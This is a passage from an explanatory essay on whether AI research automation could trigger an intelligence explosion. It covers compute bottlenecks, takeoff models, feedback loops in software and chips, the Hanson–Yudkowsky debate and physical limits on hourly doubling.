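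That makes the last human task look like the smaller obstacle, but the estimate of 3.45 depends on the strong assumption that a task is difficult only if it takes a person a long time, and that AI with a given time horizon can therefore do every shorter task. A decision that takes an experienced researcher five minutes could be harder to automate than a month of programming.

### When only the chips are left

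Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments need. Suppose a project takes 60 days of human work and 40 days of waiting for experiments to run. Even if AI does all the human work instantly, the project still takes 40 days, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic expects that once AI can build its own successors, the availability of compute and how quickly AI finds more efficient methods will determine the pace. Large training runs can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues point out, though developers can improve a finished model without repeating the whole run.

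Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can make up for a shortage of compute, for example through better-designed experiments. They looked at how companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. A company that could easily replace researchers with compute would have shifted strongly towards compute, while one that needed both in fixed proportions would have kept roughly the same mix.

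The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. In the first version of the analysis, the inputs are researchers and raw compute. When researchers became 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies used about 2.58% more compute per researcher. This elasticity of 2.58 makes the two strong substitutes.

The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading model. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. If the true value is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the company also runs more of these experiments.

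The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A single calculation became cheaper, but the leading models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive. Companies shifted their spending towards compute throughout. By the first measure, this suggests that they were substituting cheaper compute for labour, but by the second it suggests that labour was a poor replacement for compute even as compute became more expensive.

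Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They also had to estimate many wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

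The pace of progress after the last human task is automated depends heavily on whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, millions of machine researchers could keep accelerating progress on the same chips, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If they are complements, progress on the same chips could explode only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a human staff of constant size would have caused an explosion anyway. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible.

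Small experiments can partly make up for limited computing power. If researchers can predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousandth of the size, they can test a thousand times as many ideas with the same computing power. But this raises the pace only once. For progress to keep accelerating, machine researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from even smaller experiments.

### From coding to judgement to self-improvement

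In December 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published a model of these steps. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

The first stage ends when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model extrapolates METR's trend in the length of software tasks AI can complete, up to the length the forecasters consider sufficient, and adjusts for changes in compute, staff and AI's help with research. Before then, AI takes over more and more coding tasks. Faster coding lets researchers set up experiments sooner, but this helps less and less as the company runs short of compute for them.

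The second stage automates *research taste*, the judgement needed to set directions, choose experiments and learn from the results. The forecasters assume that a researcher in the top 0.1% gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI replaces the people with the weakest judgement first, so the company's average judgement initially improves slowly. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and the company no longer needs human researchers.

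There is some evidence that this change is also gradual. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and had its models suggest a next step for each. A judging model rated the suggestion of Anthropic's best model above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

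In the third stage, AI improves itself without people until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The forecasters use the same formulas in all three stages, including after the last human task is automated. In some simulations, AI then reaches superintelligence within months, while in others progress fizzles out until the company gets more compute.

The fastest runs usually depend on what the forecasters call a *taste-only singularity*, in which better judgement alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Let m be the number of times judgement doubles when algorithmic efficiency doubles once, and let β measure how much harder progress becomes. After one doubling of efficiency, judgement is 2^m times as good and further progress is 2^β times as hard. The doublings speed up if

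m > β

In the median case, m is about 0.25 and β about 0.32, so each doubling of efficiency improves judgement by about 19% but makes further progress about 24% harder. Judgement takes about four of these doublings to double. The gap between the two rates compounds over that span, so each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. If the first took six months, the fifth would take just over a year.

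AI research is fully automated in every simulation, and the doublings get faster in 38% of them. In 17%, each doubling takes less than 70% as long as the one before, so if the first took six months, infinitely many would fit into twenty months. Whether an explosion follows full automation depends on m and β.

Progress can still be very fast when m is below β, because compute keeps growing and coding keeps improving. The model defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives the following chances of going from automated coding to superintelligence.

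| Time from automated coding to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | After Lifland's adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland raised the figures mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy. AI companies could also move to kinds of research that need less compute. The three-year figure rose more because these effects take time.

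These numbers depend heavily on guesses about research taste, and the forecasters trust the model less for the pace after automation than for the dates before it. In the model, each step up in judgement multiplies the value of experiments by the same factor, even far beyond the human range. A researcher nine standard deviations above the median, for example, would have ideas about fifty times as good. Kwa, who studied the model closely, has no idea whether that is realistic. He also suspects that coding and judgement may be two ends of one continuous range of skills, which would make the boundary between the first two stages partly artificial. The dates also depend heavily on modelling choices. The December 2025 model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's April 2025 model had, mainly because the forecasters changed how they modelled AI's help with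 research.

### Eight times the code

Coding is close to fully automated at some companies, so it offers a test of how much automating one part of research speeds up the whole. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code in its products and systems. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer added about eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase as before 2025. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

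Kwa estimated how much an eightfold increase in code output raises research output. If researchers used to split their time equally between coding and other work, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, then research output is the square root of code output times the square root of other output. If code output rises eightfold and other output stays the same, each researcher gets √8, or about 2.8, times as much done.

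The result changes little with other elasticities, because the eightfold increase in code also limits which elasticities are possible. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers would have had no reason to write eight times as much. Even if coding were instant, spending all their time on other work would only have doubled it, so they would have needed at most twice as much code.

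But this argument assumes that the extra code was worth writing and that AI uses no more lines than people do. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If the true factor is 1.8, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain per researcher to 2.1. If half of the remaining code is also nearly worthless, the gain is only 1.5. Redwood Research had earlier made a similar point, guessing that engineers might be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to write. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but some colleagues at METR think Kwa has inferred too much from a single measure.

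Making researchers more productive speeds up AI progress by less than the productivity gain, because progress also needs compute. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's estimate is far higher. In a company survey in March 2026, the median respondent reported getting about four times as much done with AI. Anthropic thought that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about fortyfold if we take the survey at face value. Greenblatt is very sceptical of that estimate.

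We can apply both estimates to Kwa's figure of 2.8 if we assume that every 1% gain in researchers' speed raises the pace of progress by the same fraction of a percent. AI progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast by Greenblatt's guess and about 1.2 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate. So an eightfold increase in code may speed up progress by well under a factor of two, even before we allow for padding.

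### When the last task would matter

Automating the last human task would be a threshold if that task had been holding back a large amount of machine labour. Suppose a laboratory's chips can do 10,000 times as much research work as its staff, but a person has to do 1% of the tasks, and no amount of other work can replace them. The laboratory then does only 100 times as much research as the staff could do alone. If AI learns to do the last 1%, research becomes a hundred times faster almost at once, provided that experiments don't run short of compute.

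A build-up like that would be easy to notice, because most of the company's chips would be idle or doing work of little value. The company could gain a great deal by shrinking the last task, splitting it up or doing without it. Even before AI could do the whole task, the company would probably find a way to remove much of the delay. A legal requirement for human approval, or a kind of judgement that nobody knew how to train, could make the build-up last longer.

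Otherwise, automating the last task is more likely to complete a gradual speedup, and a company may already have gained most of the speed by then. After that, the pace no longer depends on how many researchers a company can hire, but compute and the difficulty of finding new ideas still limit it. With a fixed supply of chips, progress keeps accelerating only if the loop strength is above 1, which full automation doesn't guarantee.

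Companies' own safety rules also set thresholds that could be reached before the last task is automated, even while people still choose every experiment. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Anthropic's threshold is reached when two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace are compressed into one. OpenAI's "High" threshold is reached when a model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

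## Does the growth happen in one system or across many?

Anthropic and OpenAI apply these thresholds to their own models and research, which makes sense if a speed-up would happen inside one company. But improvements could also build up across many laboratories, chip designers and factories. AI development as a whole might then accelerate without any single company seeing anything unusual in its own results.

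### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. The foreword to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which collects their posts, gives the main question as whether generally intelligent AIs will be able to improve their own abilities very quickly, or "foom". The two debated it again in person in 2011, according to the book.

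Yudkowsky thought one system could improve itself in isolation and leave everyone else behind. A reader's comment on the essay *Hard Takeoff* quotes him as expecting a "discontinuity" when an AI understands AI theory the way human researchers do. Such a system could redesign both its code and the process that improves that code.

Hanson expected AI to develop more like farming or industry. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises this view, many people invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention helps with others, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. Firms buy improvements from each other and copy the rest, so no firm gets very far ahead. Hanson doubts the opposite scenario, in which a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds one big innovation in the architecture of its AI and then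 advances very quickly. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes his description of this scenario in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

Much depends on how fast rivals copy the leader compared with how fast the leader improves. Suppose rivals take three months to copy each of the leader's improvements. If the leader's algorithms double in efficiency every six months, they are about 1.4 times as efficient as its rivals'. If the doubling time falls to one month and copying still takes three, they are eight times as efficient. So Hanson could be right about the AI industry at its present speed, and Yudkowsky could be right once it speeds up. But AI that makes research faster would probably make copying faster too.

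The scenario of a small team with tiny resources no longer looks realistic, since the leading companies employ thousands of researchers and own huge stocks of chips. The reader who quoted Yudkowsky suspected that an AI's working code would be short and already well optimised, and that a learning process would create the mind. Modern language models fit that description fairly well. Such a system needs training runs to improve much, because it would gain little from rewriting its own code. The data and chips for those runs come mostly from outside, so complete isolation is unlikely.

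A single company could still pull far ahead without being isolated. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* considers a scenario in which one company gains 10 or 100 times the intellectual capacity of today's scientific community while the rest of the world looks much as it does now.

### Foragers, farmers and industry

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models two million years of world output as three successively faster growth modes, each with a steady doubling time.

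| Growth mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Growth in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 580-fold by 2000 |

When Hanson revised the paper in 2000, the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years. In the model, this is because the economy was still partway through a slow transition from farming to industry.

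Hanson calls the transition to farming sharp and the transition to industry smooth. In the fitted equation, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the old rate and the new one. The weight on the new rate takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90% in the farming transition, and about 430 years in the industrial one. The farming transition is sharp only relative to the pace of growth that followed it, because it lasted fewer than three of the farming economy's doubling times, while the industrial transition lasted nearly 70 of the industrial economy's.

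In this model, no single inventor or region drove the transition to farming or to industry. Farming populations grew alongside foragers for several thousand years before farming made up most of the economy. Hanson tentatively suggests that the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists drove the transition to industry. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. A fast-growing sector can thus exist for a long time inside a slow-growing economy before it changes the overall growth rate.

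Hanson's explanation for why the faster growth modes did not begin earlier is that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This is a kind of threshold, but it applies to the whole economy, so no one person or machine has to cross it.

Hanson forecast another growth mode by assuming that it would be faster than industry by about the same factor as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors. He treated the growth of animal brains, in which the largest brains doubled in size every 34 million years, as the mode before foraging. The three past speedups imply a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Even the shortest is more than 200 times as long as the hour in Vinge's sentence.

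The close agreement between these three figures is misleading. Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponentials to the same data. It fits almost as well as the three modes, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, but its estimates of the next doubling time range from 18 days to four years. The start date of the next mode is even less certain. If the industrial mode multiplied output by as much as farming or foraging did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as the growth of animal brains, the date would be 2072.

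How abrupt another transition would be is just as uncertain. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the growth rate would take about six weeks to go from 10% to 90% of the way to its new level if the transition were as sharp as the one to farming, or three years if it were as smooth as the one to industry. In Hanson's smooth example, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

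Hanson had only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, and had to infer output from them. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson describes the data on foraging and early farming as "pretty poor". In the abstract of a later version of his paper, he claims only that history "weakly" suggests another mode.

It isn't clear that separate growth modes exist. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, successive doublings of world output since the year 0 took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, which looks more like continuous acceleration. That pattern broke down after 1975. A doubling that ended that year took 15 years, but the next took 20. Hanson also tried a single accelerating curve, but its average error was 10%, and it reached infinity in 2004. The three-mode model fits better partly because it has more adjustable constants. A participant in the discussion *Does economic history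 point toward a singularity*, who had modelled such data, doubted that elaborate mathematics adds much to an informal argument when the data are this bad.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that there is a trend but questions whether extrapolating it is justified, and prefers predictions based on known causes. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds it unclear how much weight to give such trends, and whether to extrapolate from the long acceleration or the recent slowdown. In two past transitions, growth sped up greatly without any one actor pulling far ahead of the rest. But neither involved a mind that could redesign itself, so the next speedup may not follow the same pattern.

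### Three loops at different speeds

The cause that matters here is AI's help with making AI, and it can work in several ways. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three feedback loops:

- **Software.** AI improves algorithms, training data and the ways in which models use computation.
- **Chip design.** AI does the research and design work of companies that develop chips and the machines for making them.
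- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more chips, including the factories that make them.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) assesses each loop with a number r, which is how many times the result doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The threshold for r is 1, as it is for loop strength, but the two numbers differ away from that threshold.

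Estimates of r for software range from 0.8 in computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. An overall estimate that allows for limited experiments and for gains in ability is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought therefore gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration on its own.

Chip design has had much higher returns. Forethought starts from an r of about 5 for all research on hardware, then reduces it to 3 by assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs. Better chips also let developers train smarter AI, which might double r to 6, but falling returns bring it back to perhaps 4. Forethought then lowers the estimate by an unspecified amount because experts think current chip technology is nearing fundamental limits. The probability for this loop is only about 65%, even though the estimate is well above 1.

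The returns to chip research can be high even though, as Thorstad stressed, each advance has become much harder. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. Computing power therefore doubled nearly five times for each doubling of investment. If the extra computing power could have done the research, it would have provided far more than the 18-fold increase in effort that progress required. So falling research productivity doesn't by itself prevent acceleration.

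In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which gives an r of 1, the threshold. Any improvement in robot technology raises r above 1, unless raw materials become scarce faster than innovation can make up for it. Forethought estimates about an 80% chance that this loop alone sustains acceleration.

The loops also differ in how quickly an improvement speeds up further progress. A new algorithm can improve the next model within months. A better chip design must be manufactured first, and expanding production requires new factories and machines. 80,000 Hours expects the software loop to take a few months to transform AI, and the hardware and robot loops to take five to twenty years.

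So the loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, which explains some of the disagreement about takeoff. People who expect a fast takeoff usually have the software loop in mind and come from mathematics, philosophy, physics or computer science, according to 80,000 Hours. Those who expect a slower one are often economists, and they emphasise chips and robots.

Each loop could also cross its threshold at a different time. The software loop might go above 1, use up the easy improvements and fall back below 1 before the first chips designed entirely by AI were manufactured. Chip design could cross years later, and production later still. There would then be three thresholds, and AI companies might not own the system that crossed the last one.

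The loops can also reinforce each other. Forethought adds their r values, so a software loop at 0.8 and a chip-design loop at 0.5 would together be strong enough to accelerate progress. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design combined, and about 90% for all three loops.

If the loops succeeded or failed independently and one success were enough, those chances would be about 83% and 97%. Forethought's figures are lower because the same problem could weaken every loop. For example, if extra intelligence helped little with research, progress in both software and chip design would be slower. Forethought's figures come from what it calls a rough research note. They leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so the real chances are lower.

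### Sectors that pay for each other's research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback loops in one economic model. Research and automation in each sector make research in other sectors more productive. For instance, better chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers. The economy also produces more as technology improves, and some of the extra output pays for more research.

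Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. For a single sector we can write this as

T + E > D

A 1% improvement in technology speeds up further progress by T% through better research tools and machine researchers, and by another E% through the research that higher output pays for. It also slows progress by D% because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

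If T is 0.4 and D is 0.6, progress that relies on technology alone slows down. If E adds 0.3, the total of 0.7 exceeds D, and the growth rate rises by about 0.1% with every 1% improvement. An AI laboratory might therefore be unable to sustain acceleration by itself but able to do so as part of an economy that keeps reinvesting in research. With several sectors, we have to trace the gains around the whole network, since better software may lead to better chips, which in turn improve software.

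Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. The infinite value indicates very rapid growth and is not meant as a forecast for year six.

Automating 5% of tasks can matter this much partly because the returns to chip research are high. If machine and human tasks have an elasticity of substitution of 1, doubling the machine labour on 5% of the tasks raises research effort by only about 3.5%. But if chips double in quality five times for each doubling of effort, as in Forethought's starting estimate, that 3.5% makes them about 19% better and adds roughly 0.25 to the total r. A software loop with an r of 0.8, too weak alone, would then be just strong enough.

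This depends heavily on how well machine work can make up for a shortage of human work. If the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5, automating 5% of tasks would raise research effort in a sector by at most about 11%, however many machines there were. At an elasticity of zero, the limit would be about 5%. Either gain would happen only once. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, but that requires the share of automated tasks to keep rising.

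The full automation of software research is an equally strong assumption, because the six years can't begin until companies have achieved it. The simulation also uses recent trends in AI progress to predict what research will yield later. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that spending on computing hardware rose about 2.5-fold a year during the period of those trends. Growth that came with such large increases in outside money may not continue at the same rate when AI has to earn the money itself.

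Some evidence suggests that the economic loop already works. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading companies' computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. But revenue can grow very quickly in a new market, and nobody yet knows whether this growth will last. Cunningham and colleagues leave for future work both estimating the condition for sustained acceleration with economic loops included and modeling software, hardware and data as separate sectors. Six years is close to the short end of the five-to-twenty-year range that 80,000 Hours gives for the hardware loops.

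### Two laboratories, one threshold

Companies that do the same kind of work can also speed up each other's research. Burtsev extends the reproduction number R to a network, in which an improvement made in one laboratory may also help another.

In this example, two laboratories are identical. An improvement of size 1 in either one leads to further improvements of size 0.7 in the same laboratory in the next development cycle. It also leads to improvements of size 0.4 in the other laboratory, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. The table shows the effects of one improvement that the first laboratory makes.

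| Cycle | No exchange | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Both, with exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1.46 |

Without exchange, the effect soon dies out. With exchange, it grows by 10% per cycle, because each laboratory keeps 0.7 of its own gain and receives 0.4 of the other's. The pair has a reproduction number of 1.1, although neither laboratory reaches 1 alone. In mathematical terms, 1.1 is the *spectral radius* of the table of effects

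K = (0.7 0.4; 0.4 0.7)

where each row belongs to the laboratory that receives the improvements. The spectral radius is the factor by which the effects multiply in each cycle in the long run.

Exchange between the two laboratories raises the reproduction number only if it goes both ways. If the second laboratory copies the first but gives nothing back, the number stays at 0.7, however good the copying is. If 0.4 flows in one direction and 0.1 in the other, the number rises to 0.9. A follower that only catches up with the leader therefore doesn't bring the pair any closer to the threshold.

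The two laboratories could also cross the threshold without any change in their AI. If they became more secretive and each passed on only 0.2, the reproduction number would fall to 0.9, and it would return to 1.1 if they went back to publishing freely. Measurements inside one laboratory would not show the change.

Burtsev simulated three networks to separate the effects of exchange, research effort and delay. Effort is relative to a reference level. AGI again means 50% of the assumed limit on ability, and ASI means 80%.

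| Network | Effort | Delay in years | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The open network reaches ASI first and with the least effort, even though each member on its own is below the threshold. Global competition reaches AGI first because its members work harder, but then falls behind because improvements spread more slowly and less evenly.

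Burtsev chose all these values for illustration, and real exchange may be weaker. Competing companies often look for the same improvements, and a discovery helps little if a company has already made it. Companies also have good reasons to hide their best methods. The 0.4 in the example represents how much one company's discoveries speed up another's research, which is harder to measure than either company's own progress.

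### Is intelligence itself social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the idea of one giant mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond any one person's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand the wider economy they served, but the system as a whole could manage that economy.

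Their most direct evidence about AI comes from *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like an internal debate, with questions and checks between different points of view. Strengthening this conversational pattern improved accuracy on hard problems. The pattern also became more common when researchers trained models only to give correct answers.

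This is good evidence that debate helps reasoning, but it doesn't count against Yudkowsky's 2008 view, because the whole debate takes place inside one model, which one company can own and copy. If a single system can contain a society of thinkers, it depends less on outside contributors.

Evans and colleagues expect future growth to look more like a city's than like one mind's, with billions of people working alongside even more AI agents. An agent with a difficult problem could copy itself, give each copy a part of the problem and combine the results. Growth across many agents could still be abrupt, because copies can start work in seconds, while a city has to wait for people to arrive.

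Size alone doesn't make a group intelligent. *New report*, an outline of Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "The World", a large crowd that had to agree on each move. Chess is a hard test for the view that growth happens across many systems, though, because players can't divide a single move as researchers can divide a project.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe four routes beyond human-level AI that can operate at the same time: more computation, new methods, recursive self-improvement and collective intelligence. They define superintelligence as a system more capable than large human organisations, and many cooperating agents might meet that standard even if none did so alone. They think the future may look more like a series of large changes than a single step.

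They also describe three ways for AI to improve itself, which differ in how easily the gains spread:

- **Genetic** improvement changes the design of AI systems, including their code and chips. A company can keep such changes secret.
- **Memetic** improvement comes from reusable products of earlier thinking, such as proofs, software tools and training data. Once published, these can help anyone.
- **Cooperative** improvement comes from specialisation and division of labour, and needs many agents.

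Human intelligence has grown mainly in the second and third ways since our species appeared, because genetic change is slow. AI developers can change a system's design directly, so the first way may matter much more for AI. That is a reason to expect more growth within single companies than human history suggests.

Genewein and colleagues are also unsure how much a group of similar models gains from working together. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, but a group of AI agents is often one model given different instructions. The gains from such groups today often come from doing more work in parallel, not from real specialisation. A persuasive mistake could also spread through the whole group.

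AI agents have a great advantage over human organisations because they can share information far faster. The head of a large company can't talk to every employee, but an AI in that position could come close. If a million copies of one model shared everything they learned, it would be hard to say whether they were one system or many.

Whether such a group reinvests its gains matters more for the feedback loop. If specialisation lets 100 agents do the work of 110, output rises by 10% once. That gain can lead to another if the group uses the savings to run ten more agents, which can specialise further. As in a single laboratory, the process sustains itself only if each round brings enough new gains to make up for the growing work of coordination.

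## What would technology have to deliver for progress to double every hour?

Improvements need chips, electricity and time for experiments, whether they build up inside one laboratory or across a whole industry. Vinge's newborn mind at least doubles its thinking every hour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every seven months, or about 5,100 hours.

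This growth will probably slow. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, and total capacity can't grow faster than sales for long. The table adds two of the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the record for data centre power from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and the trend in chip efficiency from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

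| Quantity | Doubling time | Times slower than hourly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency, at tenfold a year | 3.6 months | 2,600 |
| World AI computing capacity | 7 months | 5,100 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, at threefold a year | 7.6 months | 5,500 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | 6,600 |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre | 10 months | 7,300 |
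| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 2 years | 17,500 |

Gains in computing capacity and algorithmic efficiency multiply each other. With the higher estimate for algorithms, their product doubles every 2.4 months, which is about 1,700 times too slow to double every hour. Chip efficiency is not counted separately because the figure for computing capacity already includes it.

### More chips

If chips don't become more efficient, twice the computing takes twice the power. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, one of the largest, has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. If a 1-gigawatt site doubled every hour, after 12 hours it would need more than the world's average electricity output of roughly 3,600 gigawatts. After 28 hours it would need more power than all the sunlight reaching the Earth provides, and after 59 hours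 more than the Sun gives off. At today's prices, the first 12 doublings would cost about $130 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

Savings inside the data centre would not help for long. Epoch AI reports that the AI chips use only about 40% of its power. If cooling, networking and everything else needed no power, the same supply could run 2.5 times as many chips, which is little more than one extra doubling.

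Construction would stop the doubling well before energy ran out. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, and Epoch AI projects more than 9 gigawatts by 2029. That is almost five doublings in about three years, compared with about five hours at one doubling an hour. Chip factories and large power plants also usually take years to build. Lead times may lengthen as projects grow. In one extrapolation, Epoch AI assumes that lead times increase by a year with each tenfold rise in a laboratory's stock of compute, a rise that would take 3.3 hours at one doubling an hour.

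Existing factories could not keep up either. A wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, spends roughly three months in a modern factory. If output doubles every hour, the factory has to start enough wafers now to meet the output required three months from now, about 2,190 doublings later. It would have to start about 10^659 wafers for each one it finished, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The supply of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, would also have to keep up. Epoch AI found that these were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025.

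A sudden burst of growth could still use chips that are already installed. Burtsev simulates a case in which ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, while the available compute grows by about 28% a year. If the world has eight times the compute that AGI requires when AGI arrives, hardware never delays ASI. If it has only twice as much, hardware becomes the limit partway to ASI. An eightfold surplus is only three doublings, or three hours of growth at one doubling per hour.

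### Better chips

More efficient chips would get more computing out of the same power. There is a physical minimum, called Landauer's limit, to the energy that a computer turns into heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how close today's kind of chip can come to the minimum energy. A transistor has to hold its bit reliably, which probably takes ten to a hundred times the minimum energy. Even a simple 4-bit multiplication switches at least 30 transistors, and perhaps as many as 3,000. Each signal also has to charge a wire, and in modern chips the wires probably use more energy than the transistors.

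Adding up these figures, Ho and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. That leaves fewer than eight doublings. The ceiling is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, so the number of doublings could easily be five or ten. At the present pace, eight doublings would take about 16 years.

Moving data is a large part of the problem. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit calculation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5, so fetching one 16-bit number uses more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Chips can therefore become more useful without doing more arithmetic. Epoch AI's measure of the capacity to run AI agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

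Different kinds of chip might go much further. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume that one calculation has to erase about ten bits. Landauer's limit is then about 3 million times above today's efficiency, or 21 to 22 doublings away. Cooling the chips lowers the minimum energy per calculation, but on Earth the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the chips saved.

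Reversible computing could get below Landauer's limit by not erasing information. Ho and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because it would require a substantial redesign of today's chips. Reversible circuits also save energy by switching gradually, so they are better suited to doing a lot of computing slowly than to running a single AI faster.

### Faster thought

Extra chips can make each hour feel longer to a single mind only if they make that mind faster. Language models generate text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Large models typically generate tens to a few hundred tokens a second, and specialised hardware can reach thousands.

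Memory speed largely determines this pace. An H100 can read through its 80 gigabytes of memory about 42 times a second. If a model fills that memory and needs all of it for every token, it can write only about 42 tokens a second for one user. Engineers can split the model across ten chips, so that each has a tenth as much to read, but then the chips have to exchange results many times for every token.

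Signals also take time to travel. Light covers only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100, as Ho and colleagues point out. If a model writes 100 tokens a second and has 100 layers that must work one after another, each layer has a ten-thousandth of a second to do its part. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so distance hardly matters. But if the model's speed doubled every hour, light would travel less than 2 millimetres in the time available for each layer after one day, and about the width of an atom after two.

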